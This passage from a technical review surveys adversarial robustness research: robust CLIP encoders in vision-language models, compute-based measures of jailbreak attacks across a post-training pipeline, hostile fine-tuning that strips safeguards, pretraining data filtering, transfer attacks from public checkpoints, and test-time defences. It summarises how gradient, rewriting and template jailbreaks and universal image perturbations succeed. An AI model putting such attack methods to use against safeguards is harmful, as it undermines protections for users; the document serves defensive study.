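The last two rows show what Wang and colleagues call adversarial visual instruction tuning. PGD alters the image so that LLaVA predicts the wrong next word, and tuning trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The encoder also trains during this phase, but slowly. Tuning at 8/255 helped most against the largest attacks but lowered the caption score on clean images by more than 11 points.

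When Wang and colleagues started the same procedure from standard CLIP, the model crashed completely. They take this as a sign that adversarial pretraining is important. The crash resembles the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned standard checkpoints with a constant attack budget, most of which they fixed by increasing the budget gradually. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the crash and don't report trying a gradual increase, so the cause could be the training procedure as much as the checkpoint.

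Under larger targeted attacks, ΔCLIP led only after adversarial tuning. Attacks on LLaVA at 16/255 succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with ΔCLIP after adversarial tuning at 8/255. Without that tuning, ΔCLIP was less resistant than TeCoA. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA does well on this test because LLaVA relies less on the image when paired with it. When attacks at 4/255 failed to produce the target sentence, captions from LLaVA with TeCoA scored 65.2, compared with 121.1 for ΔCLIP without adversarial tuning.

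A robust encoder doesn't protect against harmful requests in text. Schlarmann and colleagues sent LLaVA 40 such requests, each with an image. With OpenAI's encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 when the image was unaltered and 24 when an attacker had altered it at 16/255. With the robust FARE encoder, it complied with 13 and 15, respectively. FARE removed most of the extra risk from the altered image but none of the original risk. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

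### Later encoders and outside tests

More recent methods for adapting a pretrained CLIP have improved on FARE only slightly. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its encoder, DAFT, beats FARE by 1.8 CIDEr points on captioning and 1.4 percentage points on question answering when used in LLaVA at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ΔCLIP beat FARE by 46 CIDEr points on COCO at the same budget.

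Comparisons across papers need caution because the attacks and test images vary. For LLaVA with FARE on COCO at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report a score of 40.9, Wang and colleagues report 52.8, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 67.2. ΔCLIP's 100.1 is well above all three, but its score might vary just as much between laboratories.

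Independent tests of ΔCLIP are hard to find. Fu and Zhang list it as a defence but do not test it. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses the adversarially tuned LLaVA extensively, but two of its authors also worked on ΔCLIP. Its summary table takes the score for this model from Wang and colleagues and the FARE score from Schlarmann and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues had warned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The table also uses the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, which makes the gap between the two models look larger.

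### Extra computation when the model answers

McDonald and colleagues examined whether more computation per answer helps a model resist attacks. They propose that it helps only when training has included something similar to the attacked data, so robust models should benefit more.

In one experiment, LLaVA had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object while PGD altered the image to produce a wrong answer. The prompt could also include a true description of the object and an instruction to trust that description over the image. Repeating the description made the model process more text before answering. The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 image-question pairs.

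| Model | Budget | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with OpenAI CLIP | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA with OpenAI CLIP | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP and adversarial tuning | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, attacks on the ΔCLIP version did not succeed within 100 steps, even without the description. This fits the hypothesis, although an attacker can run more steps.

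Another test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool commercial models. Asking LLaVA to describe each image before choosing a label raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% with ΔCLIP and adversarial tuning, from 56.0% to 65.5% with FARE, and from 38.0% to 44.5% with OpenAI's encoder. McDonald and colleagues count only the first two gains as significant. But FARE's gain exceeds that of OpenAI's encoder by only six images, which is weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

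They also used FARE to adversarially fine-tune the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The version they highlight was fine-tuned on about 108,000 images. Thousands of additional reasoning tokens significantly improved the model's accuracy on Attack-Bard only after this fine-tuning. However, the versions trained with smaller attack budgets were more robust with almost no reasoning and gained less from more of it. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit. Extra computation may therefore help only if the model starts out robust, but more initial robustness doesn't always bring a larger gain.

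### Frozen diffusion features

Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from them, may provide robustness without adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add a chosen amount of noise to each image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and train a small classifier on features from one of the model's inner layers. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under ten steps of PGD. A classifier with an attention layer reached 74.3% and 39.0%. The paper does not give the attack budget for these results, so they can't be compared directly with ΔCLIP's 60.0%.

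More noise generally lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, at least up to a point. On CIFAR-10, the attention classifier's clean accuracy fell from 88% with very little noise to 73% with much more, while its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 2% to 39%. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that the best adversarially trained models do better on both measures. They present diffusion features as an alternative for people who can train only a small classifier.

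Even that more modest claim is uncertain, because the CIFAR-10 results contradict one another. Linear classifiers that kept up to 61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell to 4% or 5% under AutoAttack. The attention classifier with the most noise scored 56% under AutoAttack but only 44% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. AutoAttack includes APGD, so it can't be the weaker attack. The random noise may be responsible. If the model draws new noise on every pass, each gradient is correct only for that draw, and an attack that fails on one draw might succeed on the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

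## Measurements on language models

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't shift it by 4/255, so text has no direct equivalent of the perturbation budget ε. Researchers instead limit the number of added tokens, the number of attempts or the computation. (Attacks through the image input of vision-language models still make small continuous changes, and the theory of robust in-context learning also assumes numerical inputs.)

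The attacker's aim is usually different too, since most attacks on chatbots try to obtain harmful output that the model should refuse to give, not just a wrong answer. Developers normally add resistance to these attacks after pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, and later stages (post-training) teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. This practice is therefore closer to robust fine-tuning from a standard checkpoint than to robust pretraining.

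### Resistance along a training pipeline

The success rate after ten attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's effort if one attack needs far more computation per attempt than another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the attacker's arithmetic operations. They estimate that a forward pass takes 2NL operations, where N is the number of weights and L is the number of tokens.

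The main measure is the average computation an attacker has used per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. If 35% of requests succeed after one attempt and 55% after two, the measure is the average computation used per request when two attempts are allowed. A second measure, average efficiency, is how much risk the attacker gains per operation. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50% success.

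Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three automated attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. One attack uses the model's gradients to choose a string to add to the request, another uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and the third inserts the request into ready-made templates. A separate model classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

The researchers followed one model, starting from a Llama 3.1 base with 8 billion weights, through Tulu 3, a post-training pipeline with a public checkpoint after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Each cell gives the share of requests that succeeded within ten attempts, followed by the computation needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations.

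| Checkpoint | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% / 59 | 100% / 11 | 100% / 9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% / not reached | 42% / not reached | 50% / 52 |
| After preference training | 52% / 521 | 75% / 80 | 67% / 41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% / 504 | 79% / 72 | 90% / 26 |

The base model's 100% attack success rate resembles the zero robust accuracy of standard image checkpoints, but the comparison is loose because nobody had trained this model to refuse, so the attacks had little resistance to overcome. It is also the only base model in the study.

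The model was most resistant to attacks after supervised fine-tuning and lost much of that resistance in the later training stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that rewards for checkable answers did little to reinforce refusals. They didn't test either explanation. Attacking the final checkpoint still takes about three times as much effort as attacking the base model with templates, and more than six times as much with the other attacks.

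Even safety training can make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Under the rewriting attack, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety complied with 75% of requests, compared with 98% for the original. Under the gradient attack, it complied with 67%, compared with 36% for the original. The safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look quite different from the strings that a gradient search finds.

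Larger models were harder to attack, though part of the measured gain only reflects the extra computation needed to run them. From the 0.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for templates. But a pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as many operations, so the gradient attack would have needed much more computation even if the larger model were just as easy to fool. The success rate within ten attempts, which doesn't depend on the computation per pass, fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack but only from 99% to 94% for templates. An attacker can also avoid some of the extra computation by searching on a small model. Strings found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.

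The ratios between models are more trustworthy than the absolute compute figures. The published formula and text lengths imply that the judge alone takes at least about 29 trillion operations per attempt, but the reported figure for the template attack on the base model is 9 trillion. The gradient attack was also short, at ten attempts, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

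### Adversarial training at different sizes

Text classifiers allow a closer comparison with the vision experiments. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) gave base models a new output layer and fine-tuned them on tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack adds ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to the end of a text without changing its correct label. They counted how often the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

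Many of the models tested came from Pythia, a family pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens at every size. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

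Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they generated 200 adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust fine-tuning of image models usually lowers clean accuracy.

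Standard checkpoints were therefore a sufficient starting point for these tasks, but the tasks are much easier to defend than open-ended conversation. Each has only two classes, and the attacker may add only a short string at a known place. The larger models kept most of their resistance when Howe and colleagues moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably did so when the string was at the beginning.

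Larger models needed fewer rounds of training but more total computation, because each round cost more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to measure how quickly that total grows. He registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes and fitted

$$B(N) = aN^\alpha$$

where N is the number of weights and B is the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion weights.

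On spam, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Defending a model ten times larger therefore takes about 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as much computation, while pretraining it takes ten times as much because all the models saw the same number of tokens. The computation used for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. FARE used a similarly small fraction of the computation that went into CLIP's original training.

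On the other three tasks, the estimates of α for training on strong attacks were between 0.35 and 0.49. Models trained on random strings never reached the 10% target. Similarly, the network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise remained easy to fool.

The exponent is uncertain because the training procedure also changed with model size. The smallest model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the training attack grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore faced weaker attacks for longer, which probably inflated the compute they needed and made compute appear to grow more slowly with size than it does. Among the four smallest models, which were trained for the same number of rounds, α could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The spam estimate also uses only two random seeds per size.

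Howe and colleagues found that when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. This was true for every model size they studied, though the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew.

### Hostile fine-tuning and filtered pretraining data

Someone who fine-tunes a published language model may want to remove its safeguards, whereas the vision experiments assume that whoever fine-tunes a checkpoint wants it to be robust. Robustness to adversarial inputs offers little protection against this, because the attacker can change the weights that produce the refusals.

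*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involve fine-tuning. The researchers searched for effective settings for each kind and counted only attacks that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%, so the altered models were still useful. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack.

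Pretraining can build in resistance that is harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without this text. The strongest filter removed every document flagged by a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main pretraining set. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

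The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood. The researchers measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions and with a harder test that scores each possible answer separately.

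This is strong evidence that the timing of a defence can matter, though 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining suitable text, since their dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to create.

The filtered models could still use the missing information to answer questions when a prompt contained it. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt when they were used together.

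In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30.

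The advantage under hostile fine-tuning was much smaller. To restore medical performance to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a post-training method for removing knowledge. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many as RMU, much less than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over other safeguards. The two studies differ in model size, subject, baseline and test, so the advantage of filtering may depend heavily on the setting. For every method Rathi and Radford tested, larger models needed less hostile fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

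Filtering training data limits what a model knows, so it is better suited to removing knowledge than to changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to attack after safety training. They suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce toxic text or try to comply with a harmful request, whereas facts about pathogens come from relatively few documents. But filtering doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning to refuse. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. Their document-filtered model struggled to distinguish medical questions from others.

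Some knowledge is harder to separate out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on much the same skills.

None of these filtering experiments included adversarial training during pretraining. They support removing dangerous knowledge early, but they don't show that starting adversarial training in pretraining makes a model better at resisting hostile prompts.

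### Safeguards lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, just as ordinary fine-tuning can erase an image model's robustness. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their hostile fine-tuning with the same settings but replaced the biothreat papers with unrelated Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking still quickly became ineffective, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change.

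The comparison is unusually well controlled because the researchers trained all the models themselves and changed only the fine-tuning text. It suggests that circuit breaking hid the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover, and Wikipedia text evidently taught them too little to matter. Fine-tuning a filtered model on biology papers might give a different result. These were base models without instruction training, so the experiment tests for hidden knowledge rather than refusals.

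*JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores models' safety over several turns of conversation in Japanese. It compares two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion, so greater size didn't prevent the loss.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three families of medical models but a consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical. In some cases, the format of the examples may matter more than their content. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most damage.

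## Adapting a public checkpoint for a security-sensitive task

Anyone can download a public checkpoint, including people who want to attack the systems built on it. After linear probing, an attacker who has the checkpoint knows every weight of the finished model except those of the output layer. After full fine-tuning, the backbone differs from the public one, but the two may still share enough features for the same perturbation to fool both. The attacker can therefore prepare perturbations without querying the deployed system.

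### Attacks prepared on a public backbone

Ban and Dong published PAP, an early attack of this kind, in 2022. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026), PAP needs no knowledge of the pretraining data or the new task's data. The same paper measures the effect of a later attack, AdvEncoder, on classifiers built from public ResNet-18 backbones. These came from eleven pretraining methods, each applied to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

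The attack budget was 10/255. Averaged over the eleven methods, accuracy on six tasks ranged from 50.5% to 93.3% on clean images and from 12.8% to 54.2% under attack. Accuracy under attack was lowest for photographs of house numbers, where it fell from 65.2% to 12.8%, little more than the 10% expected from guessing a digit.

These classifiers apparently consisted of a few new layers on a frozen backbone, which is the easiest case to attack. Full fine-tuning may reduce the damage, but it doesn't remove the vulnerability. In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, patterns built against a standard ImageNet checkpoint also fooled networks fine-tuned from it.

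An attacker may not need the checkpoint that the target was fine-tuned from. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attacked 85 models using only a public CLIP model, public images and the names of the target's classes. The attack, UnivIntruder, produces a single pattern that pushes many different images towards a class the attacker chooses. Its highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.2% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. Against commercial services, it succeeded up to 84% of the time on image search engines and up to 80% on vision-language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

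These are all best cases, so typical rates may be much lower, and newer commercial models may respond differently. But the attacks did not require the targets to share weights or training data with CLIP, so keeping the checkpoint's name secret is weak protection.

Adversarial training covers perturbations prepared elsewhere if they stay within the budget, because robust accuracy accounts for every allowed perturbation, whatever its source. A model with a true robust accuracy of 60% at 4/255 keeps at least 60% accuracy against any 4/255 attack prepared on its public backbone. It has no such guarantee at 10/255, the budget that Lei and colleagues used.

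### A defence that combines three encoders

Lei and colleagues propose a defence called ZePAD, which runs three encoders (backbones) side by side. Two are public encoders from different pretraining methods, both adversarially fine-tuned. The user trains the third on clean local images only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of the three predictions. If mᵢ is the highest class probability from classifier i, its weight is

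$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

A classifier that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 has c = 2.99, and one that gives 0.6 has c = 0.81, so the more confident classifier gets 3.7 times the weight. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on unmodified images and the adversarially trained ones more confident on attacked images.

The table shows average clean accuracy and accuracy under AdvEncoder, in per cent. The attacker knew one of the two public encoders.

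| Pretraining data and new task | Undefended | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 22.4 | 93.6 / 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 (similar photographs) | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to road signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 |
| ImageNet to STL-10 | 63.7 / 36.0 | 80.6 / 71.0 |
| ImageNet to road signs | 70.1 / 14.2 | 94.3 / 70.1 |
| ImageNet to house numbers | 65.2 / 12.8 | 94.4 / 85.8 |

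Lei and colleagues call the defence "zero-sacrifice" because clean accuracy stays the same or rises. The large rises probably have little to do with the defence, because ZePAD's encoders train on the new task's images while the undefended encoder apparently stays frozen. In the first row, where the public encoder had already trained on the task's images, clean accuracy hardly changes, which is still a good result for a defence. A fair test on the other tasks would compare ZePAD with an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same images.

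Much of the protection may also depend on the attacker's limited knowledge of the model. In one ablation, an undefended classifier had 35.5% accuracy under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.4%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%. About 60% of the gain therefore came from adding encoders that the attack was not designed to fool.

Lei and colleagues also report tests they call white-box, in which the attacker knows both public encoders. ZePAD's average accuracy under attack was 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. On four of the six tasks, the average was higher than in the earlier tests, where the attacker knew less. The two sets of tests used different encoder pairs, but a better-informed attacker should normally do more damage, so these attacks were probably weaker than they could have been with the extra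 information. They were existing methods, and none searched for perturbations against the complete system, including the local encoder and the weighting rule, as the term "white-box" usually implies.

The comparison with other defences is also uncertain. For one ImageNet encoder adapted to STL-10, ordinary adversarial training reached only 22.2% clean accuracy, compared with 82.1% for ZePAD. This low accuracy resembles the suboptimal transfer that gradually increasing the perturbation budget often fixes, so a better training schedule might narrow the gap.

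ZePAD does have a practical advantage for organizations with many tasks. After one round of adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the same encoders averaged 73.2% accuracy under attack on STL-10 and 55.0% on road signs, with only a new classifier trained for each task. But running three encoders took about 30% longer per batch and more than doubled memory use.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

Some defences leave the weights alone and alter each image before classifying it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, start from an observation about attacked images. When they added a little random noise to an image, CLIP's features usually moved less if the image had already been attacked. They measure this movement as

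$$\tau = \frac{\left\| f(x+n) - f(x) \right\|}{\left\| f(x) \right\|}$$

where f is the image encoder, x the image and n the noise. If τ is at least 0.2, their method treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise added. If τ is lower, the method runs a short "counterattack", which changes the image by up to 4/255 to move its features as far as possible from where they were. It needs no labels and no training.

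Across 16 datasets, standard CLIP averaged 61.5% accuracy on clean images and 2.7% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. With the counterattack, it averaged 59.8% and 39.2%. At 4/255, a longer counterattack raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 20.6%, with clean accuracy at 56.0%. The change in clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. With the shorter counterattack, it fell by 10.3 points on ImageNet but rose slightly on Caltech-101.

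A simpler method, which averages the predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of the image, reached 33.3% at 1/255 with no loss of clean accuracy. Its results varied by several points from run to run, and it reached only 7.8% at 4/255.

The counterattack can also supplement adversarial fine-tuning. On a FARE encoder that Xing and colleagues trained themselves, it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The gain was only two to three points for encoders fine-tuned with labels, such as TeCoA. Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to adversarial fine-tuning, which makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes, including those the counterattack makes.

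In all these comparisons, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that a defence was running. The results therefore apply to an attacker who prepares perturbations on public CLIP and sends them without adapting them to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for images that both fool CLIP and respond normally to noise. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have defeated test-time defences for other models.

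The method also moves computation from training to use. Classifying an image with a two-step counterattack takes about six times as much computation, based on a rough count of passes through the network. This may be acceptable for a service that handles few images or cannot retrain its model.

### Threat model and checkpoint

Before choosing a checkpoint, a practitioner needs to decide which attacks matter. If nobody has both the means and a motive to alter the inputs, ordinary fine-tuning with tests for blur, noise and bad weather is probably enough. If outsiders can submit images, the practitioner needs to choose a norm and a maximum perturbation size, and should assume that the attacker has the public checkpoint. Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 is little evidence of robustness to a sticker placed on an object, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

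As part of this first decision, the practitioner should also set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. Otherwise, they may accept whatever loss their preferred method produces. They should check the limit on data that resemble the intended use, since Kira and colleagues set a five-point limit, but one model lost about 12 points on new test sets.

The choice of checkpoint depends mostly on the amount of labelled data and whether a robust checkpoint of a suitable size exists. With few images per class, a robust checkpoint is the safer choice. With more data and enough compute for full fine-tuning, a standard checkpoint with much broader pretraining can do better, as the CLIP ConvNeXt did on Cars. Without labels, the realistic options are a robust CLIP model such as ΔCLIP or, against weaker attackers, a test-time defence.

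When both kinds of checkpoint are available, testing them on the user's own task takes little time and gives better evidence than an average over datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues report that one robust fine-tuning run took between 15 minutes and an hour on four Nvidia H100 chips. Comparing a standard and a robust checkpoint, each with a constant and a gradually increasing budget, would therefore take one to four hours on the same machine, plus the time needed to find good learning rates.

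### Protocol and schedule

Which weights to train depends on the checkpoint. Linear probing makes sense only if the backbone is robust and the new images resemble those in its adversarial training. The sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues can give an early warning that linear probing is unsuitable. Anyone who starts from a standard checkpoint should plan to train the whole network for enough epochs, since short full fine-tuning runs favoured robust backbones in the 1,440-configuration benchmark.

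Parameter-efficient methods suit an organization that must store many versions of a large model, but starting them from a standard checkpoint remains risky.

For a standard checkpoint, raising the attack budget gradually is normally the better choice. Clean validation accuracy is a simple check during training. If it is still near zero after ten or more epochs at a constant budget, the model has not started to learn the task, and restarting with a gradually rising budget may be better than waiting. For a robust checkpoint, a gradual increase is worth considering mainly when attacks are rare.

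### A worked choice for Aircraft

The ConvNeXt results of Ngnawé and colleagues on Aircraft, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, show how these decisions interact. The first and last numeric columns are the published clean and robust accuracies, and the middle two are calculated from them.

| Checkpoint and training budget | No images attacked | 5% attacked | 25% attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
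| Standard, constant | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Standard, scheduled | 78.4 | 76.4 | 68.3 | 38.0 |
| Robust, constant | 78.3 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 62.0 |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 49.7 |

For someone without access to a robust checkpoint, the schedule is the clear choice because it turns a useless model into one with 78.4% clean accuracy. Someone who has the robust checkpoint can rule out both standard models, since the scheduled robust model beats them at every attack rate.

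That leaves the two robust models. If a share p of the images arrive with a full-strength attack and the rest are clean, a model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

The scheduled model is 1.9 points more accurate on clean images, and the constant-budget model is 12.3 points more accurate on attacked ones. If attackers alter a fraction p of the images, the two models are equally accurate overall when 1.9(1 − p) = 12.3p, which gives p = 1.9/14.2, or about 13%. Above that threshold, the constant-budget model is better. At 8/255, the robust ConvNeXt scored 74.7% clean and 48.0% robust with a constant budget, and 78.0% and 36.5% with the schedule, so the threshold rises to about 22%.

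These thresholds are rough. Ngnawé and colleagues took their Aircraft split from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, whose test sets have at most 1,000 images, so a 1.9-point gap in clean accuracy could be chance, though the constant-budget model's 12.3-point lead on attacked images is much less likely to be. The robust accuracies would probably fall somewhat under AutoAttack.

The threshold also weights all mistakes equally. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the two models do equal expected harm when 1.9(1 − p) = 123p, and the threshold falls from 13% to 1.5%. For most security-sensitive uses, that favors the robust checkpoint with a constant budget.

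### Attackers who choose their inputs

Such an average assumes that attacks occur at a fixed rate and affect random images. A real attacker chooses which images to alter and can usually try again. Suppose the attacker needs only one mistake and submits three attacked images, picked at random. The constant-budget model classifies all three correctly with probability 0.62³, so the attacker succeeds about 76% of the time. Against the scheduled model, whose robust accuracy is 49.7%, the attacker succeeds about 88% of the time. The models still differ by 12 points, but neither offers much protection.

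An attacker with a copy of the finished model can do even better by testing images in advance and submitting only those that work. An attacker without a copy can use the public backbone as an imperfect substitute. When attackers can test images this way, the attack rate p hardly matters, and robustness helps only by leaving them fewer images that work.

Robust accuracy is more informative when the attacker needs one particular image to get through, such as a photograph that a filter is supposed to block. Even then, it is an average over the test set, and some classes may be far easier to attack than others. A practitioner who knows which mistakes would do the most harm should measure robust accuracy separately on the classes involved. Fine-tuning can't stop an attacker from retrying, but limits on repeated submissions and human review of doubtful cases address this.

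### Tests before deployment

The last decision is how to test the finished model. A short attack is enough to compare many candidates. With ten steps of an automatic version of PGD, Ngnawé and colleagues could measure a model at every budget from 0 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255, in five minutes or less. AutoAttack took at least four hours for the same measurements, and a day or more for the slowest models. That averages about 15 to 90 minutes per budget, which is practical for one or two finalists at the budgets that matter.

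Testing several budgets shows how quickly protection fades if the attacker exceeds the expected budget. In one such test, ZePAD's average accuracy fell from 79.5% at 10/255 to 57.8% at 16/255. Testing several budgets also exposes faulty tests. A large enough perturbation should defeat any classifier, so if accuracy stays high at a very large budget, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

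AutoAttack is not enough to test a system that adds anything to an ordinary network, such as random noise, several encoders or a step that cleans the image. Such a system needs an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows every part of it and tries to get around each one. If a vendor reports only standard attacks, the buyer should treat the reported robust accuracy as an upper limit, because the true figure may be far lower.

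The tests should also include perturbations prepared on the unmodified public checkpoint, because these are the easiest for an outsider to make. They also help check the other attacks. An attacker with full access to the finished model can use the same perturbations, so a direct attack should do at least as much damage. If it does less, the direct attack is too weak, possibly because of gradient masking. The safest figure to report is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

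None of this will reliably find a backdoor in the downloaded checkpoint, because the trigger can be a visible object that doesn't resemble any small perturbation. Where a backdoor would be serious, a more trusted source is reason enough to choose one checkpoint over another, even if its robust accuracy is a few points lower.
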